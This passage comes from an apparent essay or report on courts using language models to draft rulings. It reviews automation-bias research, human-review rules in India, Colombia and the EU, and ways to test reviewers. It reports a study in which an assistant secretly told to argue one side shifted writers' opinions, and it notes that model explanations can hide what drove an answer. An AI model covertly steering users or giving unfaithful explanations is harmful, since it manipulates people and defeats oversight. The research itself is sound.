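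A total of 65 is three standard deviations above that, so chance would be a poor explanation. But a judge who handles ten of these cases will typically see six or seven go to the landlord, which would not seem unusual. No single tenant could prove the bias on appeal either, because a fair judge might also have ruled against her.

Even the total of 65 would be open to dispute, since the landlords may have had slightly stronger cases. A court could get better evidence by running two versions of every file, one unchanged and one with the suspect detail removed or the parties' names exchanged. Because the answers vary by chance, it would have to run each version repeatedly. With 20 runs per version, 100 files would require 4,000 answers, but somebody would only have to count who won.

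An individual judge has neither the files nor the time to run this test. A court administration could run it if its contract with the supplier gave it access to the exact model its judges use. It would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model, because Young's results varied widely even between models from the same developer.

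## Experiments on how well people check a machine's work

A court administration can test a model on thousands of files, but a judge with a single draft can only read it carefully. Researchers have measured how well people do this kind of checking, mostly in medicine and bail decisions, and more recently with law students.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias causes. In an error of commission, people follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, they fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. Suppose the eviction draft states that the tenant never complained about the heating, although her complaint is in the file. A judge who signs it makes an error of commission. If the draft also leaves out the tenant's argument that the landlord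 accepted rent after giving notice, a judge who never considers that argument makes an error of omission.

### Why people stop checking

People come to trust a machine that is usually right. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

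Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The exact figures do not apply to judges, because a mammogram is hard to interpret and a radiologist can't look up the right answer the way a judge can look up a precedent. But a good legal tool is wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, so its users get fewer chances to learn to doubt it.

People also check a machine's work less well when checking is difficult or time is short. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, said that human overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

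Fluent writing probably makes people worse at checking a machine's work, though the evidence is indirect. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this effect plausible but found no study that tested it directly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), researchers had language models write judgments for the exam that qualifies people to sit on Poland's National Board of Appeal. The judgments had serious legal faults, but the examiners praised their style and at first thought the judgments looked legally valid. In experiments with 288 lay people, described in Stuff, participants who didn't know whether legal advice came from ChatGPT or a lawyer were more willing to act on ChatGPT's. The researchers think its more complex language may be one reason.

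Shared responsibility is another likely cause. A judge may assume that her clerk has looked up the cases, while the clerk assumes that the judge will.

### Judges who disagree with risk scores

The best evidence about real judges concerns risk scores, which are much simpler than language models. A formula turns a defendant's age and criminal record into a few numbers and a recommendation. Judges often don't follow these recommendations closely, which suggests that they don't accept whatever a machine tells them.

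*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of a risk score in real bail hearings, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the score for every arrested person. If the case number ended in an even digit, the judge received a printout with the score and a recommendation. Otherwise the judge decided without it. Either way, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and could hear from the lawyers.

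In the 1,891 cases analysed, seeing the score made almost no difference to how many people the judge released without cash bail. The number was 705 of the 948 people whose scores the judge saw, and 705 of the 943 whose scores the judge didn't see.

The printout had some influence that these totals don't show. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared each decision with the recommendation for that case. Without the printout, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases. With it, that figure fell by 5.6 percentage points, or roughly a fifth. The judge became slightly harsher towards people with high scores and slightly more lenient towards people with low ones, and the two changes cancelled out in the totals.

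The small increase in agreement did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The recommendations were worse than the judge at predicting who would miss a court date or commit a violent crime, and they tended to be too harsh, so the judge was right to disagree with many of them.

The same research group ran a trial in four Utah counties, and *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from it. Judges made the first bail decision alone, from paper files, which is closer to how a judge reviews a draft. Their decisions were far harsher than the score's recommendations. Judges set cash bail despite a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see the score, and in 46.1% when they did. Among only the cases where the score recommended release, the shares were about 80% and 72%.

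Virginia's judges have used risk scores in sentencing since the early 2000s. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared nonviolent offenders just on either side of the cut-off for a recommendation against prison or jail. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore affected sentencing, but judges followed it for fewer than half of the people who received it, and they seemed to use the scores less over time.

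The judges had a clear reason for some of their disagreement with the formula. It scores young defendants as riskier because young people reoffend more often, while judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If the judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of going to prison or jail would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones. It rose by 4, which is good evidence that the judges had a view of their own. But some of their departures from the recommendations are much harder to defend, because they were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores.

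Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this research in *Man and Machine* and concluded that it does not suggest over-reliance. They found at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and think this should calm lawyers' fears of automation bias. Green (2021) was much more pessimistic after reviewing 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security while faulty systems stay in use.

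Judges who often reject a machine's recommendations are not rubber-stamping them, but to oversee the machine well they must reject its advice when it is wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges in which some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it, while others made worse ones. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will miss court or reoffend.

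### From a score to a draft

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left document-writing tools out of their review, so their reassurance doesn't extend to drafts. Disagreeing with a draft takes more work than disagreeing with a bail score, because the judge has to write another draft rather than just make a different order. A draft also gives her reasons for only one result, whereas a score comes without an argument, so she has to supply the reasons whichever way she decides.

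The high rate of disagreement in the bail studies therefore probably doesn't carry over to drafting with language models, but two other findings are more likely to. Judges who have their own information and a firm idea of what matters, such as a defendant's youth, can resist a machine's advice. Advice can also influence a judge who often rejects it, without anybody noticing in an individual case. Researchers detected this influence in Wisconsin only because they could compare hundreds of cases with and without the printout.

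### Law students and judges with a language model

The experiment closest to a judge's review of a model's work comes from Stanford. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies debt cases in Los Angeles in which the borrower never replied. The court may then rule for the company that bought the debt, but only if the company's papers meet more than a dozen legal requirements. Court staff have about four minutes to check each case, which averages 55 pages.

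The researchers first audited 188 cases that companies had won. The court should have refused 4% of them outright and awarded less money in 10%. In another 32%, it should have made the company correct errors before ruling. The cases dated from 2023 and 2024, and the errors were in the companies' filings, so human review can fail badly even when no language model is involved.

In the experiment, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Half worked unaided. The others saw recommendations from a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the tool indicated whether the papers satisfied it and quoted the passage it relied on, which the student could open in the original document.

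Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it and took 25.9% less time. The cases contained 89 failures to meet a requirement. By the paper's figures, assisted students caught about 75 (84%) and unassisted students about 67 (75%). The largest gain was in spotting companies that asked for more money than they had originally claimed, where assisted students caught 17 of 18 errors and unassisted students caught 11.

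The students noticed most of the tool's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without the tool got right. This is automation bias, though the tool helped more than it hurt in this experiment.

The result is encouraging for courts, with some reservations. The students had more than twice as much time as real court staff, no backlog, and a checklist that may have improved their work by itself. They also answered narrow factual questions, such as whether the papers include the date of the last payment. Unlike the question of whether a landlord behaved reasonably, these can be answered by finding the right page.

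A much larger trial involved real judges but did not test whether they caught errors. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT but only a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the course. In a district with a typical number of judges from the first group, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly.

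Stable appeal rates are some evidence that quality did not collapse, but only weak evidence that judges checked carefully, because people appeal only when they notice an error and can afford to challenge it. The chat logs are more informative. Judges with the specific training asked the assistant fewer open-ended legal questions and asked for more help with improving and summarising text, where a judge can check the output against something she already has.

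Another worry is that people who use a model early in their work will understand the law too poorly to check anything later. Four professors at the University of Minnesota tested this on about 100 law students using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model. According to Midwest Frontier AI, one group used it from the outset and the other only to edit a final version. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that early users did better work faster, and that the benefit continued when they no longer had the model. This surprised the researchers, as one of them, Daniel Schwarcz, explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*

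The Minnesota result counts against the assumption that using a model necessarily weakens legal reasoning. But the students used the model to learn the material and then had to work without it, which a judge who receives a finished draft may never have to do. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) adds that AI can be counterproductive when it replaces careful reasoning altogether.

### How suggested text changes a writer's opinion

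A draft might influence a judge even if every statement in it is true. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that offered to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue for one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it. In a survey afterwards, they were also more likely to say they held that opinion.

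Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same effect in two newer experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not stop their attitudes from shifting.

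People seem not to notice this influence. *Reactive Writers* (2026) draws on an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions and interviews with 19 writers. Many took up the model's suggestions before working out their own ideas, and then developed those suggestions. They still felt in full control because they could always edit the text. A judge could sincerely say the same about a draft, so her confidence that the ruling reflects her own view is weak evidence that it does.

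Even people who write first may prefer the machine's version. Participants in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and then edited a model's version. They preferred the model's paragraph in 63% of 4,503 cases. In about half of those, they said it expressed their opinion better than their own had. They may well be right, since many people struggle to put their views into words. But a judge who chooses the better-written paragraph should check that it hasn't changed her reasons.

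These experiments probably exaggerate the effect on judges. The participants were members of the public writing about general questions, who had heard no witnesses and had no duty to be impartial. Suggestions that appear while someone is writing have a stronger effect than arguments written in advance, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, perhaps because people adopt views they helped to write. A judge who reads a finished draft may therefore be less influenced than one who writes a ruling while a language model completes her sentences.

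Some studies of doctors are also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics, where some specialists saw patients whom a chatbot had already interviewed. Researchers could not reliably tell those specialists' notes from notes written without the chatbot's help, which suggests that the specialists had not simply copied its assessments.

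Doctors can also be too sceptical. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), they trusted one model's incorrect answers in 67 cases and distrusted its correct ones in 37. A judge could make the second mistake by ignoring a sound precedent because a machine found it. Training that only makes judges more suspicious could therefore lead them to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones.

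### Thirty citations and one reviewer

How much checking a draft needs depends on how often the tool is wrong. The 2024 error rates that Magesh and colleagues found for commercial legal tools are now mainly of historical interest.

In newer tests, error rates vary widely with the tool and the task. In a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, law students completed six legal tasks with Vincent AI (a tool that retrieves legal sources), with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. According to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), work done with Vincent AI contained hallucinations about as often as work done without AI, while o1-preview added new ones. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on Indian law. The models did well on established contract principles and old cases, but their rate of confident wrong answers reached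 31.7% where Parliament had recently changed the law. A judge should be especially careful with a draft that relies on a new statute.

Suppose a ruling cites 30 precedents and each has a 2% chance of being false. This is a made-up rate, but it lies between the lowest and the latest that Liu and colleagues measured in ChatGPT's legal drafts. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance that the draft contains at least one false citation is

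1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 45%

Now suppose that a reviewer catches 80% of the false citations. The chance that any given citation is false and remains in the ruling falls to 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, and the chance that the signed ruling contains at least one is

1 − 0.996^30 ≈ 11%

If nobody checked, a court that issues 500 such rulings a year would sign about 227 with a false citation. Review would reduce that to about 57, which is still more than one a week.

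An 80% catch rate isn't pessimistic, since the assisted students in Los Angeles caught 84% of the faults in a company's papers. Those faults are not the same as false citations, though. To bring the share of flawed rulings down to 1%, the reviewer would have to catch about 98% of the false citations. Checking all 30 citations by hand would take an hour and a half at three minutes each, and the Los Angeles staff have four minutes for a whole case, so software should do as much of the checking as possible.

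False citations tend to cluster in difficult drafts, which would lower these figures. Reviewers' mistakes also cluster. If a judge checked every citation perfectly in 80% of her rulings and none in the rest, on her busiest days, about 9% of her rulings, or 45 in 500, would still contain a false citation.

### Noticing what a draft leaves out

A false citation appears in the draft, so the judge knows which document to look for. If the draft leaves out the tenant's argument about accepted rent, she has no cue in the text to look for it, and the remaining paragraphs may still be accurate and follow logically from one another.

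To notice that a draft omits an argument, a judge has to compare it with everything the parties argued, which means reading the file that the draft was meant to save her from reading. A summary by the same model may not help, because it can leave out the same argument.

Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026), in *Law or Flaw*, randomly gave criminal justice students either an excerpt from a real court decision or an AI-generated summary of it, and asked both groups the same questions. Students with the summary could not answer correctly or fully because it lacked the necessary detail. The questions exposed the gaps for these students, but a judge reading a draft has to think of the questions herself.

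The Los Angeles experiment suggests a partial answer. Its students worked through a fixed list of requirements, so they had to consider whether a document was missing. A contested case has no fixed list, but before opening the draft the judge could make one from the parties' filings, with a line for each argument, and then check whether the draft responds to each. This would show her if the draft had missed a decisive point that one side had raised, though not one that neither side had thought of.

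### What researchers have tried

Asking the machine to explain itself has a poor record as a safeguard. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect. It also cites a study in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. These findings matter for courts because a draft ruling consists largely of explanation.

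Showing people the source works better than giving them an explanation. Worledge and colleagues designed their tool around earlier research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they could check it against evidence. Their experiment can't show how much the quotations helped, because no group received the recommendations without them. They also describe a trial by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students. In that trial, AI highlighting of important passages in legal complaints cut working time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries saved no time and did not improve the work. A court choosing software might therefore prefer a tool that directs judges to the relevant pages of a file over one that lets them avoid opening it.

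A tool could also withhold outputs when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) reports that people made fewer bad decisions overall when they did not see a medical system's uncertain outputs, but missed more of the cases that needed attention. A judge might assume that somebody had checked a citation because there was no warning beside it.

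Many people recommend that the judge make up her mind before she sees the draft. This seems sensible, but forming an opinion first only partly protects people from being swayed by a machine. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of a deliberately biased AI system. They changed their answer 32.7% of the time when the system disagreed with them and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. A judge should have more confidence in her view of a case than a volunteer has in a quick impression of faces, so she may be swayed less often.

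Whether a judge decides before or after seeing the AI's draft may also matter less than supporters of deciding first expect. *AI Consilium* reports a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. Still, the parties are entitled to a judge's own decision, which gives judges a reason to decide first that doctors don't have. The dated note that would help an appeal court would also let the judge see where the draft had changed her view.

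A court could also plant known errors in drafts and count how many its reviewers find. No published trial seems to have tested this with judges or lawyers who review a model's drafts. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* reports a survey of 380 law students in which those who had come across invented citations said they checked more often. This hints that planting errors might lead reviewers to check more. But students who check more are also more likely to come across invented citations, so the experience may not have caused the habit.

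Even if planted errors did not make anyone more careful, they would give the court a figure that it now has to guess. Suppose an administration puts 50 false citations into drafts over a year and the reviewers find 40. The estimated catch rate is 80%, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 5.7 percentage points

so the true rate is probably between about 69% and 91%. The planted errors would have to resemble the ones that models really make, including real cases that don't support the point and arguments that somebody has deliberately removed. The administration would also need a reliable record of every planted error, so that it could correct the ones that reviewers missed before a judge signed the ruling.

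## Rules that require a human to review the machine's draft

India's draft regulations, Colombia's guidelines and the European Union's AI Act all depend on human review, but they differ a good deal in what the judge must do and write down. None expressly requires a court to measure how well its reviewers work, which it could do by planting errors in drafts.

### India's draft regulations

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) are not yet in force. The Court's AI committee published the draft on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 15 July. Justice Narasimha, who sat on both cases about invented precedents, heads the committee, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* (2026). An association of Supreme Court lawyers urged caution, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's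 Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026). On 24 November, the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still described the rules as a draft and reported that many judges already use AI for research and for dictating orders. Once final, the rules would take effect in a state's courts only on a date set by the chief justice of its high court.

The draft defines "human in the loop" as "mandatory human review, supervision and verification" of what an AI system produces, with a human keeping the final decision and responsibility for it. Regulation 20 requires a human in the loop whenever AI performs adjudication or sentencing, along with "independent judicial evaluation" of the output. It also forbids reaching a judgment based solely on AI-generated information or analysis, and nobody may relax these prohibitions.

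A rule against relying "solely" on the model is easy to satisfy. A judge who skims a draft ruling in the landlord's favor, corrects a date and signs it could say that she did not rely solely on the model. Independent evaluation is a better standard, but the draft rule does not define it.

Regulation 19 lists permitted uses, including legal research, finding precedents, checking citations and summarising documents. Each use needs written approval in advance and an officer to supervise and verify it. The regulation doesn't list drafting rulings as either permitted or prohibited, so a court would need separate written approval for it, with reasons. The conditions for drafting would therefore depend on whoever grants that approval.

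Under Regulation 8, officers are accountable for decisions they make with AI and can't use a hallucination to excuse a palpably wrong decision. They must take "reasonable care" to verify the AI's output before using it. Supreme Court Observer notes that the draft offers little guidance on what counts as reasonable care. If confirming that a cited case exists is enough, a judge who did so would have caught three of the six bad authorities in the insolvency order but missed at least the two real cases with invented paragraphs.

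Regulation 8(3) lets the responsible officer skip verification "for reasons to be recorded in writing". This can make sense, for example when a judge hearing an urgent petition at night for a prisoner's release has only a machine translation of a police document and no translator until morning. But the exception isn't limited to emergencies. The draft regulations do not list acceptable reasons, so a backlog might qualify. They also do not require the officer to tell the parties or to check the output later.

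The exception also conflicts with the definition of "human in the loop", which makes verification mandatory. Since nobody can relax Regulation 20, a court could hold that the exception never applies to adjudication, but the drafters should say so. A judge would be unwise to rely on the exception for precedents anyway, because under the Supreme Court's July holding a single invented precedent can undo her ruling.

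The exception requires a judge to write down her reasons only if she skips verification. If the file contains no note, an appeal court could not tell whether she checked every citation or ignored the rule. The draft handles machine transcripts better, because an officer must review each one and certify that it is accurate.

Under Regulation 43, courts must tell the parties in good time when an AI tool materially assists with case management, document analysis or administration in a way that may affect their case. They must also declare their own AI use on a standard form. No provision expressly requires them to keep prompts (the instructions a user gives a model) or drafts. Each court must keep an AI register, but it records approved systems, their audits and incidents, not which rulings they were used to draft.

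A judge can ask a lawyer which AI system they used, how much it contributed and how they checked it, but the draft rules don't give the lawyer a matching right to ask the judge. A party harmed by a prohibited use may apply for a remedy, but they must first find out about the use and then apply to the court that used the system.

### An explanation that need not be true

Regulation 20 bans any "undisclosed, opaque, or unexplainable" AI system that may materially affect a person's rights. A system counts as explainable if, on request, it can give someone without technical knowledge a comprehensible account of the reasoning, factors, weightings and process behind an output.

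Almost any language model can produce text of this kind. If the judge asks why the model favoured the landlord, she will get a clear paragraph about notice periods. The definition includes no test of whether that paragraph is true. In Young's word searches, about two-thirds of the visible answers did not mention the cue that had apparently influenced the model.

A defender could fairly reply that an account of how the system "arrived at" its output has to be accurate. But nobody can yet fully establish what produced a language model's answer, so on this reading the ban would probably cover every language model, including the research tools that Regulation 19 permits. The draft also defines a "black box" as a system whose internal logic nobody can understand, typically one built with deep learning. Language models are built that way, so the same model could be both a black box and explainable.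 Courts will probably prefer the looser reading, which doesn't require an accurate account and so excludes very little.

A better definition would require the explanation to predict what the system does. Suppose a model's explanation is that it favoured the landlord because of the notice. Court staff could change the notice and see whether the result changes, then restore it and see whether removing the remark about the landlord's reputation changes the result. They would need only access to the tool, so they could do this in the yearly audits that the draft already requires. A single test before approval would not be enough because, according to Supreme Court Observer, suppliers often update commercial models without announcing it publicly.

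### Colombia's duty to disclose prompts

Colombia's guidelines took effect in December 2024. Article 9 of the Higher Council of the Judiciary's agreement requires judges and staff to verify that an AI tool's results are true, relevant and sufficient, and to check its sources. The sufficiency requirement is useful because a draft can be true and relevant in every line yet ignore a tenant's argument about accepted rent. The guidelines don't explain how a judge should look for what is missing.

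They are less clear about how far a model may help with a ruling. Article 4 permits using a model, with special care, to simulate possible decisions in a specific case and to assist with decisions on standard, recurring legal problems. Article 8 bars staff from using AI to solve legal problems at all. It also forbids them to give reasons or decide by relying "exclusively" on a tool's answers, a word with the same weakness as "solely" in India. Unpaid rent is a standard, recurring legal problem, so a clerk who wants a draft eviction ruling could find support in Article 4 and a prohibition in Article 8.

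The disclosure rule in Article 10 is much more exact than India's. When AI use ends up affecting a substantive decision, the judge or clerk must state in the file or the ruling:

- the tool, the model and the company that supplies it, and the date of use
- that they read, understood and accepted the terms of use
- what they used it for and how, including the prompts
- where its text appears, marked off with quotation marks, bold, italics or something similar

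Padilla's ruling met much of this almost two years before the rules were issued, because he had copied his four questions and the answers into it. But he had used the free version of ChatGPT, and under Article 8 staff should now avoid free versions of commercial chatbots.

The prompts would be the most useful part for an appeal judge, because they would show whether the clerk asked for a ruling in the landlord's favour or for the best case on each side, which no one could learn from the draft. But Article 10 does not require the judge to list what she checked. She must declare that she read the supplier's terms of use, but not that she opened the precedents. An appeal judge would know what the model was asked to do and which words it produced, but would still have to trust that the judge had reviewed them.

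Marking the model's text works only if the judge copies it word for word. Article 10 covers results that she "incorporates" as well as those she reproduces, so she should still disclose text she has reworded, but nobody could tell from the ruling if she didn't.

### Is anyone complying?

There is no good measure of compliance in Colombia. The surveys mostly show what judicial staff thought when the rules were new or did not yet exist. In a July 2024 survey by the Higher Council of the Judiciary, about 30% of respondents had used AI tools at work, mainly commercial and free ones, and almost 92% wanted guidelines. Gutiérrez and Peralta (2025), in *Usos, percepciones y gobernanza de los sistemas de inteligencia artificial*, report on three surveys in which 91% had no formal training in AI and between 75% and 88% thought judicial staff needed mandatory rules. People who ask for rules may be more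 likely to follow them, but this is speculation.

The Blavatnik School of Government's *Colombia* (2026) profiles AI in the country's justice system as of March 2026. Judges reported using ChatGPT and Copilot unofficially for drafting and summarising, and said they resolved more cases in less time. Colombia's guidelines bind about 38,000 judges and staff but contain no sanctions of their own, and the judiciary had no structured training programme.

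Ordinary law can fill some of this gap. On 2 December 2025, the day of the Supreme Court's ruling on the Cali draft, Bogotá's higher tribunal annulled a conviction because the sentencing judge had cited judgments that did not exist. The tribunal attributed the false citations to automated or AI-assisted drafting and made disciplinary referrals. These cases prove that some courts broke the basic rules on checking or evidence, but they can't show how common such breaches are, since they came to light through an accidental upload and through citations that somebody looked up.

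Nobody seems to have published a count of the declarations that Article 10 requires. The Council could fairly easily take a random sample of rulings and estimate the share that carry a declaration. It could then compare that with the share of drafters who admit in an anonymous survey to using AI on rulings. If 30% of drafters admitted it and 1% of rulings carried a declaration, most of those drafters would be ignoring the rule. A smaller gap would be harder to interpret, because some drafters might use AI on only a few of their cases. Article 15 already requires the Council's technology unit to collect and report information on AI use.

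### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act mainly regulates AI tools and the organisations that supply and use them. Annex III classes a system as high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. A tool that proposes who should win an eviction case clearly qualifies.

The Act's high-risk class excludes purely ancillary administrative work that does not affect the outcome of individual cases, such as removing names from judgments or handling messages between staff. Article 6 also exempts a system if it does not materially influence decisions and only, for example, performs a preparatory or narrow procedural task or improves work that a human has already completed.

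The same drafting tool could fall on either side of this line, depending on how the judge uses it. If she has written half a page of reasons and the model turns it into formal prose, a supplier could fairly argue that the tool only improves completed human work. If she has only decided for the landlord and the model finds the reasons, the human work was far from complete. The classification also depends on the supplier's intended use, and the supplier of a general chatbot may never have intended it for courts. A court that puts such a chatbot to a high-risk use may take on the supplier's duties under Article 25, but a clerk using the chatbot is unlikely to know that.

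Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stay aware of automation bias. A court using the system must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

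The law rightly recognises automation bias, but awareness of it is a weak remedy. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' writing experiments, people warned about a biased assistant still changed their attitudes. Article 14 also mostly concerns what the overseer is able to do. A supplier could satisfy it with clear instructions, links to sources and a button for rejecting the draft, even if the judge never opened a link or pressed the button.

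High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, and the organisations that use them must store the logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't require a court's logs to show who reviewed a draft or which sources the reviewer opened. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, and the logs must identify them. The legislators could have required similar proof of human review from courts, but did not. Six months is also short for litigation. The Georgia divorce order was more than a year old when the appeal court ruled on it.

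The Act gives the parties more than India's draft does, because anyone significantly affected by a decision may ask the court to explain the AI system's role in it. That could help the tenant if the court's drafting tool counts as high-risk and the court answers honestly.

Courts and suppliers have more time to prepare than the original Act gave them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include court systems, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

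### Softer guidance elsewhere

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published voluntary guidelines for courts in 2025. The Blavatnik School of Government calls Colombia the first country to implement them, though Colombia adopted its own rules in December 2024, while UNESCO was still writing the guidelines. The Colombian agreement acknowledges UNESCO's advice, so the two texts influenced each other to some extent, and a judiciary without rules of its own could borrow from either.

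The American federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 leaves most choices to individual courts. It advises users to verify everything AI produces, warns against delegating decisions to it, and suggests they consider whether to disclose its use. Charles Grassley wanted more. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, he asked the judiciary for "decisive and meaningful guidance" and warned that Congress would step in if the judiciary did not fix the problem.

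Guidance for judges in England and Wales is nearly the opposite of Colombia's on disclosure. Judges generally don't have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment, including their use of AI if they follow the guidance. They are still personally responsible for whatever is issued in their name, and the guidance advises them not to use AI for legal analysis.

### Should the ruling say that a model helped?

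The English position is quite reasonable. Judges do not list the books they consulted or attach their clerks' memos, and the losing side can challenge the published reasons no matter who prepared them. Disclosure can also do harm. A tenant who reads that a model helped draft the ruling against her may trust it less even if it is sound, or spend money on a hopeless appeal.

It is also hard to decide which uses of AI would count. Supreme Court Observer asks whether the declaration that India's draft requires from lawyers would cover translation software or a word processor's grammar suggestions. The same problem arises for judges, and readers would learn nothing from an AI disclosure that appeared in every ruling.

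The main argument for disclosure is that the parties can't challenge something they don't know about. Zoppo's *ChatGPT Helped Write a Court Ruling in Colombia* quotes Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, who describes the fear that a judge will ask ChatGPT for an argument or for the answer to a disputed issue, and accept it without first telling the parties and letting them object. A declaration in the ruling would come too late, because the judge would already have decided. She would have to send the parties the model's summary of the evidence, for example, and invite corrections before she ruled. That takes time, so it makes most sense where the model has selected or summarised contested evidence.

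A declaration in the ruling still helps the losing side know what kind of error to look for. A lawyer who knows that a model supplied the precedents has a reason to look up each one, while with a clerk's draft she might spend that time on the reasoning. Declarations would also let court administrators count how often judges use models, which they can now learn only from surveys.

Courts could set a threshold that exempts trivial uses from disclosure. A judge would disclose that a model had proposed an outcome, selected or summarised evidence, found precedents or written any of the reasons, but not that it had corrected spelling or formatting. Some cases would still be doubtful, such as software that rewrites a clumsy paragraph and slightly changes its meaning, but the rule could still be useful.

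A harder problem is that judges have an incentive to conceal their use of models, as Padilla's long review made plain. Requiring every ruling to state whether anyone used a model would help. A judge who had used one would then have to write something false to hide it, and most judges would be far less willing to do that than to leave a sentence out. The statement would also need to cover the use of models in text that staff or lawyers supplied, as far as the judge knew about it.

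Grassley praised a New York federal judge who requires lawyers to disclose AI use and certify that they "personally reviewed the filing for accuracy", and he urged judges to hold themselves to the same standard. A judge's certificate in those words would add little to her signature. A specific one would be more useful, such as "I opened all 21 decisions cited and read the passages relied on". That takes a few seconds to write, but a judge who had not read the passages would hesitate before signing it.

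### Keeping the prompts and drafts

Prompts and early drafts could show what a declaration can't, such as that a finding on the tenant's credibility came from the model and reached the ruling unchanged. They could also protect the judge, as a dated early draft would have protected Padilla.

The objection is that judges need to deliberate in private. A careful judge tries out views that she later rejects. She might ask a model for the strongest argument that the tenant lied, find it weak, and rule for the tenant. The landlord's lawyer could then use that argument on appeal. If she had ruled for the landlord, the tenant would see the same prompt as proof that the judge was against the tenant from the start. On a panel, the parties might learn from the prompts that one judge had wavered. Judges who expected the parties to read their prompts would probably ask fewer awkward questions, including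 the ones that test their own opinions, or ask them on a private phone.

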